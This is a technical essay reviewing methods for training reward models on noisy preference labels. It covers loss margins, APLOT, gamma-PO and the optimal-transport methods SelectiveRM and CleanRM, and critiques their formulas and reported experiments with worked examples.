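| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
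|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small and mostly on the clearest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which worried the researchers because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert notes that using preference strength this way never became standard practice.

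Results elsewhere are mixed too. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tests margins based on the difference between the two answers' scores in the dataset. These margins raised the average RewardBench score of a Gemma 2B reward model by about two points, but lowered that of a Mistral 7B model by two points with 400,000 training pairs and by five with 40,000.

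*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses "margin" in a different sense, to mean a multiplier of 1, 3 or 10 on the ordinary loss. The multiplier is largest for pairs whose quality grades are furthest apart. This gives clear pairs more weight, but if similar pairs all have the same multiplier, their fitted gap doesn't change.

Rating every pair costs money, so researchers have looked for ways to compute margins automatically. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes adjusting margins to the reward model's confidence. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) computes them with optimal transport and aims to give the largest margins to the hardest pairs, the reverse of Meta's policy.

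### Optimal transport and its entropy term

Suppose two bakeries each bake half of a town's bread and two cafés each need half of it. Delivery from the first bakery costs 1 per unit to the first café and 4 to the second. Delivery from the second bakery costs 2 per unit to the first café and 3 to the second. The second bakery can deliver more cheaply to the first café, but then the first bakery has to supply the second café, and the total cost is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. If the first bakery supplies the first café and the second bakery supplies the second, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

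Optimal transport solves this problem for any two sets of items. The cost matrix C holds the cost of every possible match, and the transport plan T holds the amount of mass that goes from source item i to target item j. Each row of T must add up to the mass that its source item has, and each column to the mass that its target item needs. Among all the plans that meet those conditions, optimal transport picks the one with the lowest total cost:

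minimise the sum of T_ij · C_ij over all i and j

Exact solvers become too slow for many uses once there are more than a few hundred items. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem several orders of magnitude faster to solve by adding an entropy term, which rewards plans that spread their mass:

minimise the sum of T_ij · C_ij − η · H(T), where H(T) = −(sum of T_ij · log T_ij)

The entropy weight η sets how much spreading is worth. In the bakery example, η = 0.1 leaves the cheapest plan almost unchanged, while η = 1 diverts 27% of each bakery's bread to the other café. The problem now has exactly one solution, as *Greedy stochastic algorithms for entropy-regularized optimal transport problems* (2018) explains, and the solution has a simple form:

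T_ij = u_i · exp(−C_ij/η) · v_j

Here u_i and v_j are scaling factors for row i and column j. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by starting with the table of exp(−C_ij/η), rescaling every row to its required sum, then every column, and repeating until both sets of sums are right. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes the algorithm in more detail. It needs only multiplication and division, so it runs quickly on the same hardware that trains the reward model.

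### How APLOT computes a margin

Li and colleagues argue that a margin should be large when two answers have similar meanings and the model scores them similarly, and small when the model already separates them well. At each training step, their method works as follows.

1. Take a batch of B preference pairs. Score every answer, and take the network's last hidden state as an embedding of the prompt and answer together.
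2. Match every chosen answer i with every rejected answer j, including rejected answers to other prompts. Compute the cosine similarity S_ij of their embeddings and the difference between their scores.
3. Set the cost of the match to C_ij = γ · S_ij + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(r(chosen i) − r(rejected j))). The setting γ balances the two parts and is normally 0.5.
4. Find the transport plan with an entropy weight of 0.1, giving every answer a mass of 1/B.
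5. Set the margin for pair i to the plan-weighted cost of its row, μ_i = sum over j of T_ij · C_ij.
6. Subtract μ_i from the pair's reward gap in the loss and update the model.

In an example batch of two pairs, the chosen answers score 1.0 and 0.5, and the rejected answers score 0.8 and −0.5. The first pair is harder on both measures because its reward gap is smaller (0.2 versus 1.0) and its similarity is higher (0.9 versus 0.8).

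| Match | Similarity | Score difference | Cost | Mass in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1 and rejected 1 (same pair) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.026 |
| Chosen 1 and rejected 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.241 | 0.474 |
| Chosen 2 and rejected 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.387 | 0.474 |
| Chosen 2 and rejected 2 (same pair) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.534 | 0.026 |

The margins are

μ₁ = 0.026 × 0.675 + 0.474 × 0.241 = 0.13

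μ₂ = 0.474 × 0.387 + 0.026 × 0.534 = 0.20

So the harder pair gets the smaller margin, the opposite of what Li and colleagues intend.

### Why the formula misses its aim

The cost of a match is high when its two answers are hard to tell apart, and optimal transport puts as little mass as it can on high-cost matches. A chosen answer and its own rejected answer share a prompt and usually a topic, so their match tends to have one of the highest costs in the row. In the example, the plan puts only 5% of each chosen answer's mass on its own rejected answer and 95% on the rejected answer from the other prompt, so the cost of the match with the other prompt's answer determines most of the margin.

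A larger batch makes this worse. Li and colleagues train on batches of 128 pairs, so even if every match had the same transport cost, a pair's own match would supply less than 1% of its margin. If the pair's own match has a cost 0.3 higher than the others, an entropy weight of 0.1 reduces that share to roughly 0.04%. The margin then measures how a chosen answer compares with rejected answers to unrelated questions.

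Those comparisons aren't meaningful, because scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt. If both scores for the first prompt fall by 2, each pair's reward gap stays the same, but APLOT's margins become 0.24 and 0.10, so the first pair now has the larger one. The harder pair originally got the larger margin, as it should, only because its scores happened to be low.

Using each pair's own cost as its margin would fit the stated aim much better. This gives margins of 0.68 for the hard pair and 0.53 for the easier one, and it needs no transport plan.

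### The size of the margins

A second problem with the printed formula is that its margins are very small. No cost exceeds 1 and each row of the plan adds up to 1/B, so no margin can exceed 1/B, which is about 0.008 for a batch of 128. At a reward gap of zero, a margin of 0.008 raises the pull from 0.500 to 0.502. In the example with 74% of labels for A, it raises the fitted gap from 1.046 to 1.050. Training with margins this small should be almost the same as ordinary training.

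Li and colleagues report large differences, so either their code does something that the formula omits or the differences have another cause. The code may multiply the margins by B, though they do not mention it. That would fix the size of the margins but not their order, since the two in the example would become 0.26 and 0.39. The code may also solve a separate plan on each of their four GPUs, in which case 128 pairs could mean 32 per GPU and a cap of 0.03. If each GPU handled one pair at a time, the plan would have a single entry and the margin would be the pair's own cost, as intended. Anyone using APLOT should print the margins during training before relying on the published results.

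When Li and colleagues varied γ, accuracy was highest between 0.4 and 0.6 and fell when either similarity or score difference dominated the cost. If no margin exceeded 0.008, changing γ could hardly have had a visible effect, so the actual margins were probably larger, unless the variation in accuracy was random. They ran this test on the same benchmarks they use to compare methods, which gives APLOT a slight advantage if they chose γ from the results.

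PointMargin, a simpler alternative, doesn't use the transport plan and instead adds up the costs in each row. In the example it gives 0.916 and 0.922, so the harder pair gets a slightly smaller margin. Here the printed formula errs in the other direction, because the sum grows with the batch. At an average cost of 0.4, a batch of 128 would give margins of about 51. For any ordinary gap s, the loss would then be almost 51 − s. Like the "unhinged" loss described earlier, it would push equally hard on every pair, however well the model already ranks it. Presumably the code averages the costs instead.

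### Results on clean labels

The first comparison used Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. The table gives pairwise accuracy. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains expert judgements of chatbot answers. GRM, the method from the hidden-states study, trains the reward model to keep predicting the text of good answers as well as scoring them.

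| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Target margin | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| Three-model ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

APLOT scores highest in every column, but Li and colleagues trained only the model in the last row. They copied the other results from the GRM study, which used batches of 16 instead of 128, a different learning rate and 8,000 test pairs from Unified-Feedback instead of 1,000. Any of the gains could come from the training settings. Li and colleagues describe the target margin in the second row as a fixed 1.0, but the copied figures are for margins computed from the dataset's scores. The table also omits a version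 of GRM with a simpler output layer, which scored 69.5% on RewardBench with the same amount of data. APLOT's RewardBench average should be 73.2%, based on the four category scores that Li and colleagues report.

For a larger test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Skywork preference data, a curated set of about 80,000 pairs. It scored 92.1% on RewardBench. An existing model with the same base, listed as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, scored 91.8%, and Skywork's own reward model scored 92.5%. When they continued training Skywork's model with APLOT, they reported a score of 94.4%, though the category scores average 93.4%. The lower figure is still nearly a point above the original score, but they did not continue training the same model with the ordinary loss, so the extra training may account for the improvement.

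The best-of-N results are more favourable. Li and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on 40,000 Skywork pairs and used them to select from up to 405 answers to each of 300 prompts. A larger Skywork reward model served as the gold reward model. With some of the alternative losses, the gold score levelled off or fell once the set grew beyond about 19 answers, while with APLOT it kept rising. This comparison used the same base model and data for every loss, so it is better evidence about the method than the first table. However, the gold model comes from the developers of the training data and probably shares some of the data's biases.

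They also used an APLOT reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The language model's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with APLOT and to 56.9 with Skywork's reward model. APLOT led on seven of the nine. Again, they did not include a reward model trained with the ordinary loss on the same data, and the benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and knowledge, which are only indirectly related to human preferences.

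### The test with 20% label noise

In the only experiment that added label errors, Li and colleagues put 20% label noise into 20,000 Skywork pairs and trained a reward model with each loss. PosReg (positive regularization) adds a term to the ordinary loss to reward high scores for chosen answers.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 71.53% | 72.92% | 72.68% | 72.38% |
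| Label smoothing | 70.62% | 76.56% | 71.28% | 72.82% |
| Target margin | 70.43% | 77.60% | 73.85% | 73.96% |
| PosReg | 71.08% | 79.17% | 75.11% | 75.21% |
| APLOT | 71.82% | 81.78% | 74.88% | 76.16% |

On Unified-Feedback, APLOT beat the ordinary loss by 0.3 points, a difference of three correct answers in 1,000 test pairs. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test in the other experiments, but these models were trained on Skywork data, so none of the three tests is in-distribution here. The near tie therefore can't show how well APLOT handles noise when the test data resembles its training data.

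Nearly all of APLOT's lead comes from HHH-Alignment. The HHH-Alignment scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 192, after rounding, so the test probably had about that many questions. APLOT's lead would then be five answers over PosReg and 17 over the ordinary loss. PosReg did slightly better than APLOT on MT-Bench. Its average works out at 75.12%, not 75.21%.

PosReg has no mechanism for finding or correcting flipped labels, yet it achieved most of the improvement over the ordinary loss, which suggests a general benefit from regularization. Testing whether APLOT resists noise would require training the same models on the same 20,000 pairs without the added errors. If APLOT's lead were just as large there, resistance to noise would not explain it.

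The results also don't show whether transport contributes anything, because the table omits PointMargin, the natural comparison for APLOT. Li and colleagues do compare the two on clean Skywork data, where both exceeded 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch. APLOT later exceeded 94%, PointMargin finished lower, and the other losses ended between 88% and 92%. The difference between APLOT and PointMargin might come from the transport plan or from the size of the margins, which would differ between the two methods under almost any reading of the formulas. A fixed margin of the same average size would be a useful control.

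### Whether hard pairs should have larger margins

Correcting the formula so that harder pairs get larger margins helps only if those pairs are labelled correctly, and a pair can look hard because its label is wrong. For example, suppose a comparison has a similarity of 0.8 and the model scores A higher than B by 1.05. The pair's own cost gives a margin of 0.53 if the label favours A, but a larger margin of 0.77 if the label is flipped.

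Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, address the same difficulty with the opposite policy. In their example, a user asks how to relieve stress from work, and the possible answers are hiking at weekends, stretching during breaks, and drinking more alcohol. A label ranking hiking above stretching is weak evidence, while one ranking hiking above alcohol is reliable. Their method, γ-PO, therefore gives close pairs smaller margins and clear pairs larger ones.

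γ-PO chooses the margins that minimise the loss plus a penalty for making them unequal. Raising a margin adds less to the loss when the reward gap is already large, so the clear pairs end up with the larger margins. For close pairs, the effect is a weaker pull. At a gap of zero, cutting the margin from 1 to 0.5 reduces the pull from 0.73 to 0.62.

Sun, Wu and colleagues present this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, but their proof doesn't support that for near ties, which are the pairs that matter, because it assumes that the change in the margin is much smaller than the reward gap. For a pair that the model ranks correctly, the formula also gives a negative smoothing rate whenever the margin is below the baseline. The comparison of pulls is a better argument for the method.

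In experiments, γ-PO improved on SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses a fixed target margin. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0% after correction for answer length, but only from 33.3% to 34.3% without it. Each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to a prompt, as scored by a strong reward model. The two scores should rarely be close, so this was not a hard test of noisy labels either.

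The experiments don't settle this, but arithmetic gives some guidance. When a comparison has a reward gap of zero, a larger margin scales the gradients from correct and flipped labels by the same factor, so the rewards change faster but training gains no information about which answer is better. If flips are random and there are many similar pairs, correct labels still outnumber flipped ones, and a larger margin widens the reward gap in the right direction.

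If most labels on the hard pairs are wrong, a target margin widens the wrong answer's lead. In the earlier dataset, where a quarter of the pairs are misleading, the fluent false answer gets 58% of the labels on those pairs and leads by 0.32. A margin of 1 on those pairs increases its lead to 0.59. In Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on the closest pairs did more damage than reversing the same number at random, which suggests that this effect could be quite harmful.

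Larger margins on close pairs also distort the relative size of preferences, even when every majority label is right. With 20% of labels flipped, preferences of 60% and 90% have fitted gaps of 0.24 and 1.05, a ratio of 4.3 when it should be 5.4. A margin of 1 on the weaker preference alone raises its gap to 0.44 and reduces the ratio to 2.4. Reinforcement learning would then give too much weight to small improvements. Meta's use of larger margins for stronger preferences counteracts the shrinkage, though not necessarily by the right amount.

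For ordinary noisy data, this favours small margins, or none, on close pairs. Large margins make more sense after experts have checked the labels, particularly if the reward model will have to choose between similar answers. The best choice may change as language models improve. Meta found that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over successive rounds of data collection, because its better models wrote answers that were harder to rank. Researchers could test this directly by flipping labels mainly among close pairs, then comparing APLOT, γ-PO and a fixed margin on the same data.

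## Filtering and correcting labels by optimal transport

APLOT uses a transport plan to set margins and treats every label as correct. Pan and colleagues instead apply transport to the labels themselves. Their method SelectiveRM, which ICML 2026 lists under the title *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*, excludes labels that fit the model's predictions poorly. CleanRM, their follow-up from October 2026, keeps every label and uses a small trusted set to estimate how often the others are wrong. Both methods train on pointwise feedback, where each item is a prompt with one answer and a label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad).

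### Matching only part of the mass

Ordinary optimal transport must move everything. If one of the two bakeries in the earlier example burns its bread, a café still has to take it. Partial transport moves only a chosen share κ of the mass, as cheaply as possible. With N items on each side, the problem becomes

minimise the sum of T_ij · C_ij, with every row and column of T adding up to at most 1/N and the whole table adding up to κ

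*Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Chapel, Alaya and Gasso, 2020) solves this exactly by adding one dummy item with mass 1 − κ to each side. Matching a real item to a dummy has the same cost for every item, and matching the two dummies to each other has a higher cost than any alternative, so the dummies take exactly the mass with the highest matching cost. An ordinary solver finds the plan for the enlarged table, and deleting the dummy row and column leaves the partial plan.

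They applied the method to a dataset with some known positive examples and many unlabelled ones. They set κ to the share of positives among the unlabelled examples, so that the plan matched those that resembled the known positives and left the rest unmatched. The user has to know that share in advance, just as a user of SelectiveRM has to know what share of the labels is correct. Optimal transport was used to handle noisy labels before anyone tried it on reward models, for example in *CSOT* (2023).

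### How SelectiveRM drops a label

SelectiveRM repeats the following steps for each batch.

1. Take the embedding z of every prompt and answer from a frozen language model.
2. Have the reward model predict the probability r̂ that each answer is good.
3. Set the cost of matching answer i's label to answer j's prediction at C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j), where r_i is the recorded label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss.
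4. Find the cheapest partial plan for a share κ of the mass.
5. Hold the plan fixed and update the reward model on the weighted loss, the sum of T_ij · ℓ(r_i, r̂_j).

Consider four answers whose embeddings are single numbers, 0, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.1. The first two answers are good and the last two are bad, but the second is mislabeled "bad". The model currently predicts 0.8, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.2, so it rates the second answer correctly despite its label. The table gives the cost of every match.

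| | Prediction 1 (0.80) | Prediction 2 (0.75) | Prediction 3 (0.20) | Prediction 4 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1: good | 0.22 | 0.30 | 2.61 | 2.82 |
| Label 2: bad (flipped) | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Label 3: bad | 2.61 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Label 4: bad | 2.82 | 2.39 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Full transport must match the flipped label to a prediction. Prediction 3 has the lowest transport cost for it, 1.03, but label 3 or label 4 would then have to move to a prediction for a good answer, at a cost of 2.20 or more. The full plan with the lowest total cost matches each label to its own answer's prediction, which is ordinary training. Each label then pulls on the model with a force equal to the difference between prediction and label, which is 0.75 for the flipped label and 0.2 for each of the three correct labels.

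With κ = 0.75, the plan needs only three of the four matches. It keeps labels 1, 3 and 4 at 0.22 each and leaves out the flipped label, which no longer affects the update.

### Why a memorised error gets through

Now suppose the model has memorised the flipped label and predicts 0.1 for the second answer. The cost of matching that label to its own prediction falls from 1.39 to 0.11, the lowest in the table. The plan keeps the flipped label and drops one of the three correct ones, which are tied at 0.22. The first answer is very close to the second in the embedding space and is labelled "good", but this doesn't affect which label is dropped.

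This happens because an answer has no embedding distance from itself, so the cost of matching its label to its own prediction is just the ordinary loss. The formula compares labels with predictions, not with other labels, and adding the distance gives matches between similar answers a lower cost than matches between dissimilar ones. Pan and colleagues instead describe the cost as high for similar answers with conflicting preferences, which would expose a label that contradicts its neighbours. Under the formula, neighbours can influence the filter only through the reward model, if training on their labels has led it to make similar predictions for nearby answers.

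When each label's best available match is its own prediction, SelectiveRM simply drops the share 1 − κ of labels with the highest loss. This is the small-loss filtering that Pan and colleagues criticise as a heuristic, and it has the same weakness as the filters described earlier.

The embedding distance matters when the transport plan can swap two labels. Suppose two nearby answers are labeled "bad" and "good" but have predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Matching each label to its own prediction adds 3.22 to the transport objective, while swapping the labels adds 0.45 plus twice the squared distance. The plan therefore swaps them if the squared distance is below 1.39. This corrects both labels if they were flipped. But if they were correct, training on the swapped labels reinforces the model's mistake.

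How often labels swap depends on the scale of the embeddings, because the formula adds squared distance to loss without a weight to balance them. With typical squared distances in the hundreds, no labels would swap and the method would only filter by loss.

A simple protection against memorisation is to judge each label with a model that has not trained on it. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on text classification and ranked held-out examples by their loss. This found label errors better than more complicated methods did. SelectiveRM could use these held-out predictions in its cost matrix. Without them, it depends on dropping a flipped label early and often enough that the model never learns it.

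### When similar answers deserve different labels

SelectiveRM assumes that similar answers deserve similar labels. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) states the assumption formally for classification: an item and its k nearest neighbours all have the same true label with probability at least 1 − δ. Pan and colleagues use a version for scores, in which the true scores of two answers differ by at most K times the distance between their embeddings.

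A small edit can make a correct reply useless. In the earlier example of a user who wants to move a meeting to 10 AM, a reply that says 10 AM and one that says 2 PM may differ only in the time. If their embeddings are close together, a reward model that varies smoothly will give them similar scores, and the label that is rarer among nearby examples will look like an error. Embeddings from a model that has already learned to judge answers should keep such replies further apart than general-purpose embeddings do.

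The assumption also doesn't help when similar answers are mislabeled in similar ways. In the earlier dataset, where a quarter of the pairs contain a fluent false answer, annotators choose that answer 58% of the time. A model that fits these labels assigns a higher loss to the correct labels, so SelectiveRM would tend to drop them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that imitates a systematic pattern could make their method fail.

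### What the two bounds cover

Pan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the loss against the true labels, which nobody can observe. If Δ is the largest value the loss can take, the bound for full transport is

true loss ≤ transport cost + Δ · (average flip probability)

The proof splits the error on answer i into three parts. The first is the difference between the predictions for i and its match j, which is limited by the distance between their embeddings as long as the reward model's predictions vary smoothly. The second is the difference between the prediction for j and i's recorded label, which is the label part of the transport cost. The third is the difference between i's recorded label and its true label, which is limited by the flip probability.

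For partial transport, the bound is

true loss on the kept samples ≤ partial transport cost + Δ · (flip probability among the kept samples)

This bound covers only the samples that the plan selects. The reward model could be badly wrong about everything the filter discards, including rare kinds of answer, without affecting the bound. Pan and colleagues also do not prove that the kept samples contain fewer flipped labels. They argue that flipped labels have a high transport cost, but this is true only until the model memorises them.

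For the four answers, Δ is 1 when the loss is absolute error. Before memorisation, the kept samples contain no flipped labels, and the bound and the true loss are both 0.15. After memorisation, the kept samples include the flipped label. The transport cost drops to 0.125, but the noise term rises to 0.25 and the true loss on the kept samples rises to 0.325.

The proofs also require a symmetric, bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Absolute error qualifies, but the experiments use cross-entropy, which has none of these properties. The proofs multiply the embedding distance by K, while training uses the squared distance with no multiplier. The bounds therefore motivate the method but are not guarantees for the version that Pan and colleagues tested.

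### Results with 20% of labels flipped

Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three datasets into good-or-bad labels, flipped 20% of the training labels in each direction and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities on the test sets. ILDE, which smooths labels according to how the classes are related, performed best overall among the 15 other noise-robust methods.

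| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport, label cost only | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Full transport, label cost and distance | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, label cost only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM has the lowest error on all three datasets, although its lead over ILDE is small on two of them. Most of the gain comes from leaving labels unmatched. Adding embedding distance to partial transport lowers the error by only another 0.002 to 0.005.

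The results in the two rows without embedding distance are hard to believe as described. With label cost alone, nothing penalizes moving a label from one answer to another, so the minimum-cost full plan assigns the "good" labels to whichever answers already have the highest predictions. Training then uses only the number of good labels in the batch and ignores which answers originally received them. A model trained this way should not beat ordinary training on all three datasets. The code probably keeps some link between answers and their labels that the description omits, and the ablation may not isolate what it appears to.

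The comparison also lacks the obvious control, which would drop the 20% of labels with the highest loss in each batch without using a transport plan. The closest method in the comparison is Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss samples for each other, like the two-model method described earlier. It scored 0.080 on HelpSteer and 0.082 on PKU-SafeRLHF, much worse than SelectiveRM. This is some evidence that SelectiveRM does more than filter by loss, but the two methods also differ in how many networks they train and how they schedule the filtering.

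Mean squared error is an awkward measure here because it can improve without changing how a model ranks answers. With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training teaches a model to predict 0.8 for answers that are certainly good and 0.2 for those that are certainly bad. Such a model would rank every good answer above every bad one and still have an error of 0.04. SelectiveRM's advantage over ordinary training on PKU-SafeRLHF is 0.032, so in principle all of it could come from moving predictions back toward 0 and 1, which would not change the answer that best-of-N selects.

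SelectiveRM's improvement probably doesn't come entirely from undoing this shrinkage. F-correction, a baseline designed to undo it, reduced the average absolute error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.273 to 0.113 but the squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. SelectiveRM seems to have corrected some wrong classifications as well. Pairwise accuracy would have settled this, but Pan and colleagues do not report it.

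HelpSteer is a harder test than the flip rate suggests. The reported errors and shares of explained variance imply that about 10% of its test labels belong to the smaller class. If the training set is similar, flipping 20% of the labels leaves 26% of answers labelled as the smaller class, 8% correctly and 18% wrongly, so 69% of the labels for that class are false. Always predicting the average label would give an error of 0.09, and ordinary training barely improves on that.

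### A small network on borrowed embeddings

The experiments train only a three-layer network with about a million weights, on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The filter is weakest when a model can easily memorise individual labels, and a full reward model, with billions of trainable weights, can do so far more easily than this small network.

The small network learned from noisy labels, but the embeddings it used may also contain information from the clean ones, because the model that produced them was probably trained on the original labels. The model's Hugging Face page, *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1*, links to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Llama 3 reward model trained on all the open preference data the group had collected. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the group's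 data mixture, which includes 340,025 samples from UltraFeedback, 37,131 from HelpSteer and 26,874 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Pan and colleagues repeated the PKU-SafeRLHF test with embeddings from Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. SelectiveRM reduced the error by 24 to 30% in every case, for instance from 0.087 to 0.066 with Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary training did about as well on these embeddings as on the reward model's, so the earlier exposure gave no visible advantage on this dataset.

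A more serious limitation is that the label flips are artificial. Pan and colleagues motivate SelectiveRM with instance-dependent noise, but their tests use one flip rate for good answers and one for bad, so an obvious case is as likely to be mislabeled as a subtle one. Random flips on obvious cases are the easiest errors to find. Chong and colleagues built datasets with real errors by human annotators and found these errors harder to detect than artificial noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM's error rose only from 0.052 to 0.057 as the flip rate went from 5% to 20%. But Pan and colleagues give no baseline at the lower rates, so it isn't clear whether the method's advantage grows with the noise.

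Nobody has tested SelectiveRM on preference pairs. One could treat each pair as a single item, embed the prompt with both answers in random order, and use "the first answer is better" as the label. One would then have to assume that similar comparisons have similar outcomes, which seems less safe than the assumption about single answers.

### Choosing κ

Performance was best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels, so κ should be about 0.8 when the flip rate is 20%. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. This is reasonable when an experimenter has added random flips to fairly clean labels, but Cleanlab's estimates for real data can be far too high. For HH-RLHF, the estimate of 38.97% gives κ = 0.61. If the true flip rate were 20%, the correct labels discarded by the filter would make up at least 19% of the dataset, even if it found every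 error.

With a fixed κ, the filter also removes the same share of labels from every batch. A batch of 64 with a flip rate of 20% contains 12.8 flipped labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the filter often removes a few too many or too few. In a batch of 512, the average is 102 and the standard deviation is 9, which is about 9% of the average rather than 25%. This may partly explain why performance improved with batch size and peaked at 512, although Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger batches better representing the data's distribution.

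For a real dataset, I would treat κ as a limit on how much data I am willing to lose and keep it high unless relabelling a random sample shows many errors.

### From the reward model to a safer chatbot

Pan and colleagues then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models by reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on three sets of jailbreak prompts and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each reply was safe.

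| Language model | Test | Ordinary training | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FFT | 21.7% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 65.8% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 95.3% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | FFT | 78.4% | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | DAN | 78.2% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

SelectiveRM comes first in all six rows, but most of the differences are small. HarmBench had 2,000 prompts, so two independent scores near 74% would have to differ by about 2.7 points to be statistically significant. Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise, but the table omits the variation between training runs, which can easily be a point or two.

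Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps to avoid over-optimisation. That is sensible for producing a good model, but it makes the test much less useful because a language model needs time to find and exploit a reward model's errors. The scores also count any refusal as safe, so a model that refused every request would get 100%. Pan and colleagues do not report whether the trained models remained helpful.

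### Why noisy labels cannot reveal their own flip rates

SelectiveRM either keeps a label or drops it. Correcting a label requires knowing its flip rates, and CleanRM starts from the fact that these can't be determined from noisy labels alone. Each answer has three unknowns: the true share of "good" judgements, the chance ε₁ that "good" becomes "bad", and the chance ε₀ of the reverse. The labels give only the observed share of "good" judgements, and as the earlier examples showed, several combinations of the three unknowns fit a share of 74% equally well.

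A few structural assumptions can close this gap when the whole dataset shares one pair of rates. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that closing it is much harder when the rates vary between items, because one must estimate functions of an input that may have tens of thousands of dimensions or more, rather than a few constants.

*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds the assumption that the closer two items are, the more similar their flip rates. It does not assume that they have the same true label, so two replies that differ only in the meeting time could have opposite true labels but equal flip rates. The assumption lets a method pool labels from neighbouring items, but pooling alone still yields one equation with three unknowns.

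Repeated labels can supply the missing equations. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the item's flip rates. In the binary case, a label is informative if ε₁ + ε₀ ≠ 1. Two labels are too few because there are three unknowns, and two equally reliable annotators provide only two independent frequencies (how often both choose "good" and how often they disagree). A third annotator raises the number of independent frequencies to three, but measuring them still takes many similar items.

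The theorem also requires a single true label behind all three judgements, so it doesn't apply where annotators' tastes differ.

### How CleanRM uses a few trusted labels

Pan and colleagues get the extra information from a small set of clean labels, which might come from an expert audit. CleanRM estimates the flip rates, then trains the reward model.

1. A small network predicts ε₁ and ε₀ for every answer with a noisy label.
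2. The method converts each noisy label r into a recovered label, (r − ε₀) / (1 − ε₁ − ε₀).
3. It computes a transport plan between the answers with recovered labels and the answers with clean labels. The cost of a match is the difference between the labels plus the squared embedding distance, with each part rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the batch.
4. It adjusts the flip-rate network to lower the total cost, and repeats.
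5. It trains the reward model on all the noisy labels with a loss that corrects for the estimated rates.

The correction works for averages. If both flip rates are 20%, a good label (1) becomes 1.33 and a bad label (0) becomes −0.33. When 74% of the labels in a region are good, the corrected labels average 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.90. If 90% of the clean labels nearby are also good, the 20% rates fit the data. Other rates also fit, since flipping 18% of the good labels and none of the bad ones would also reduce 90% to about 74%.

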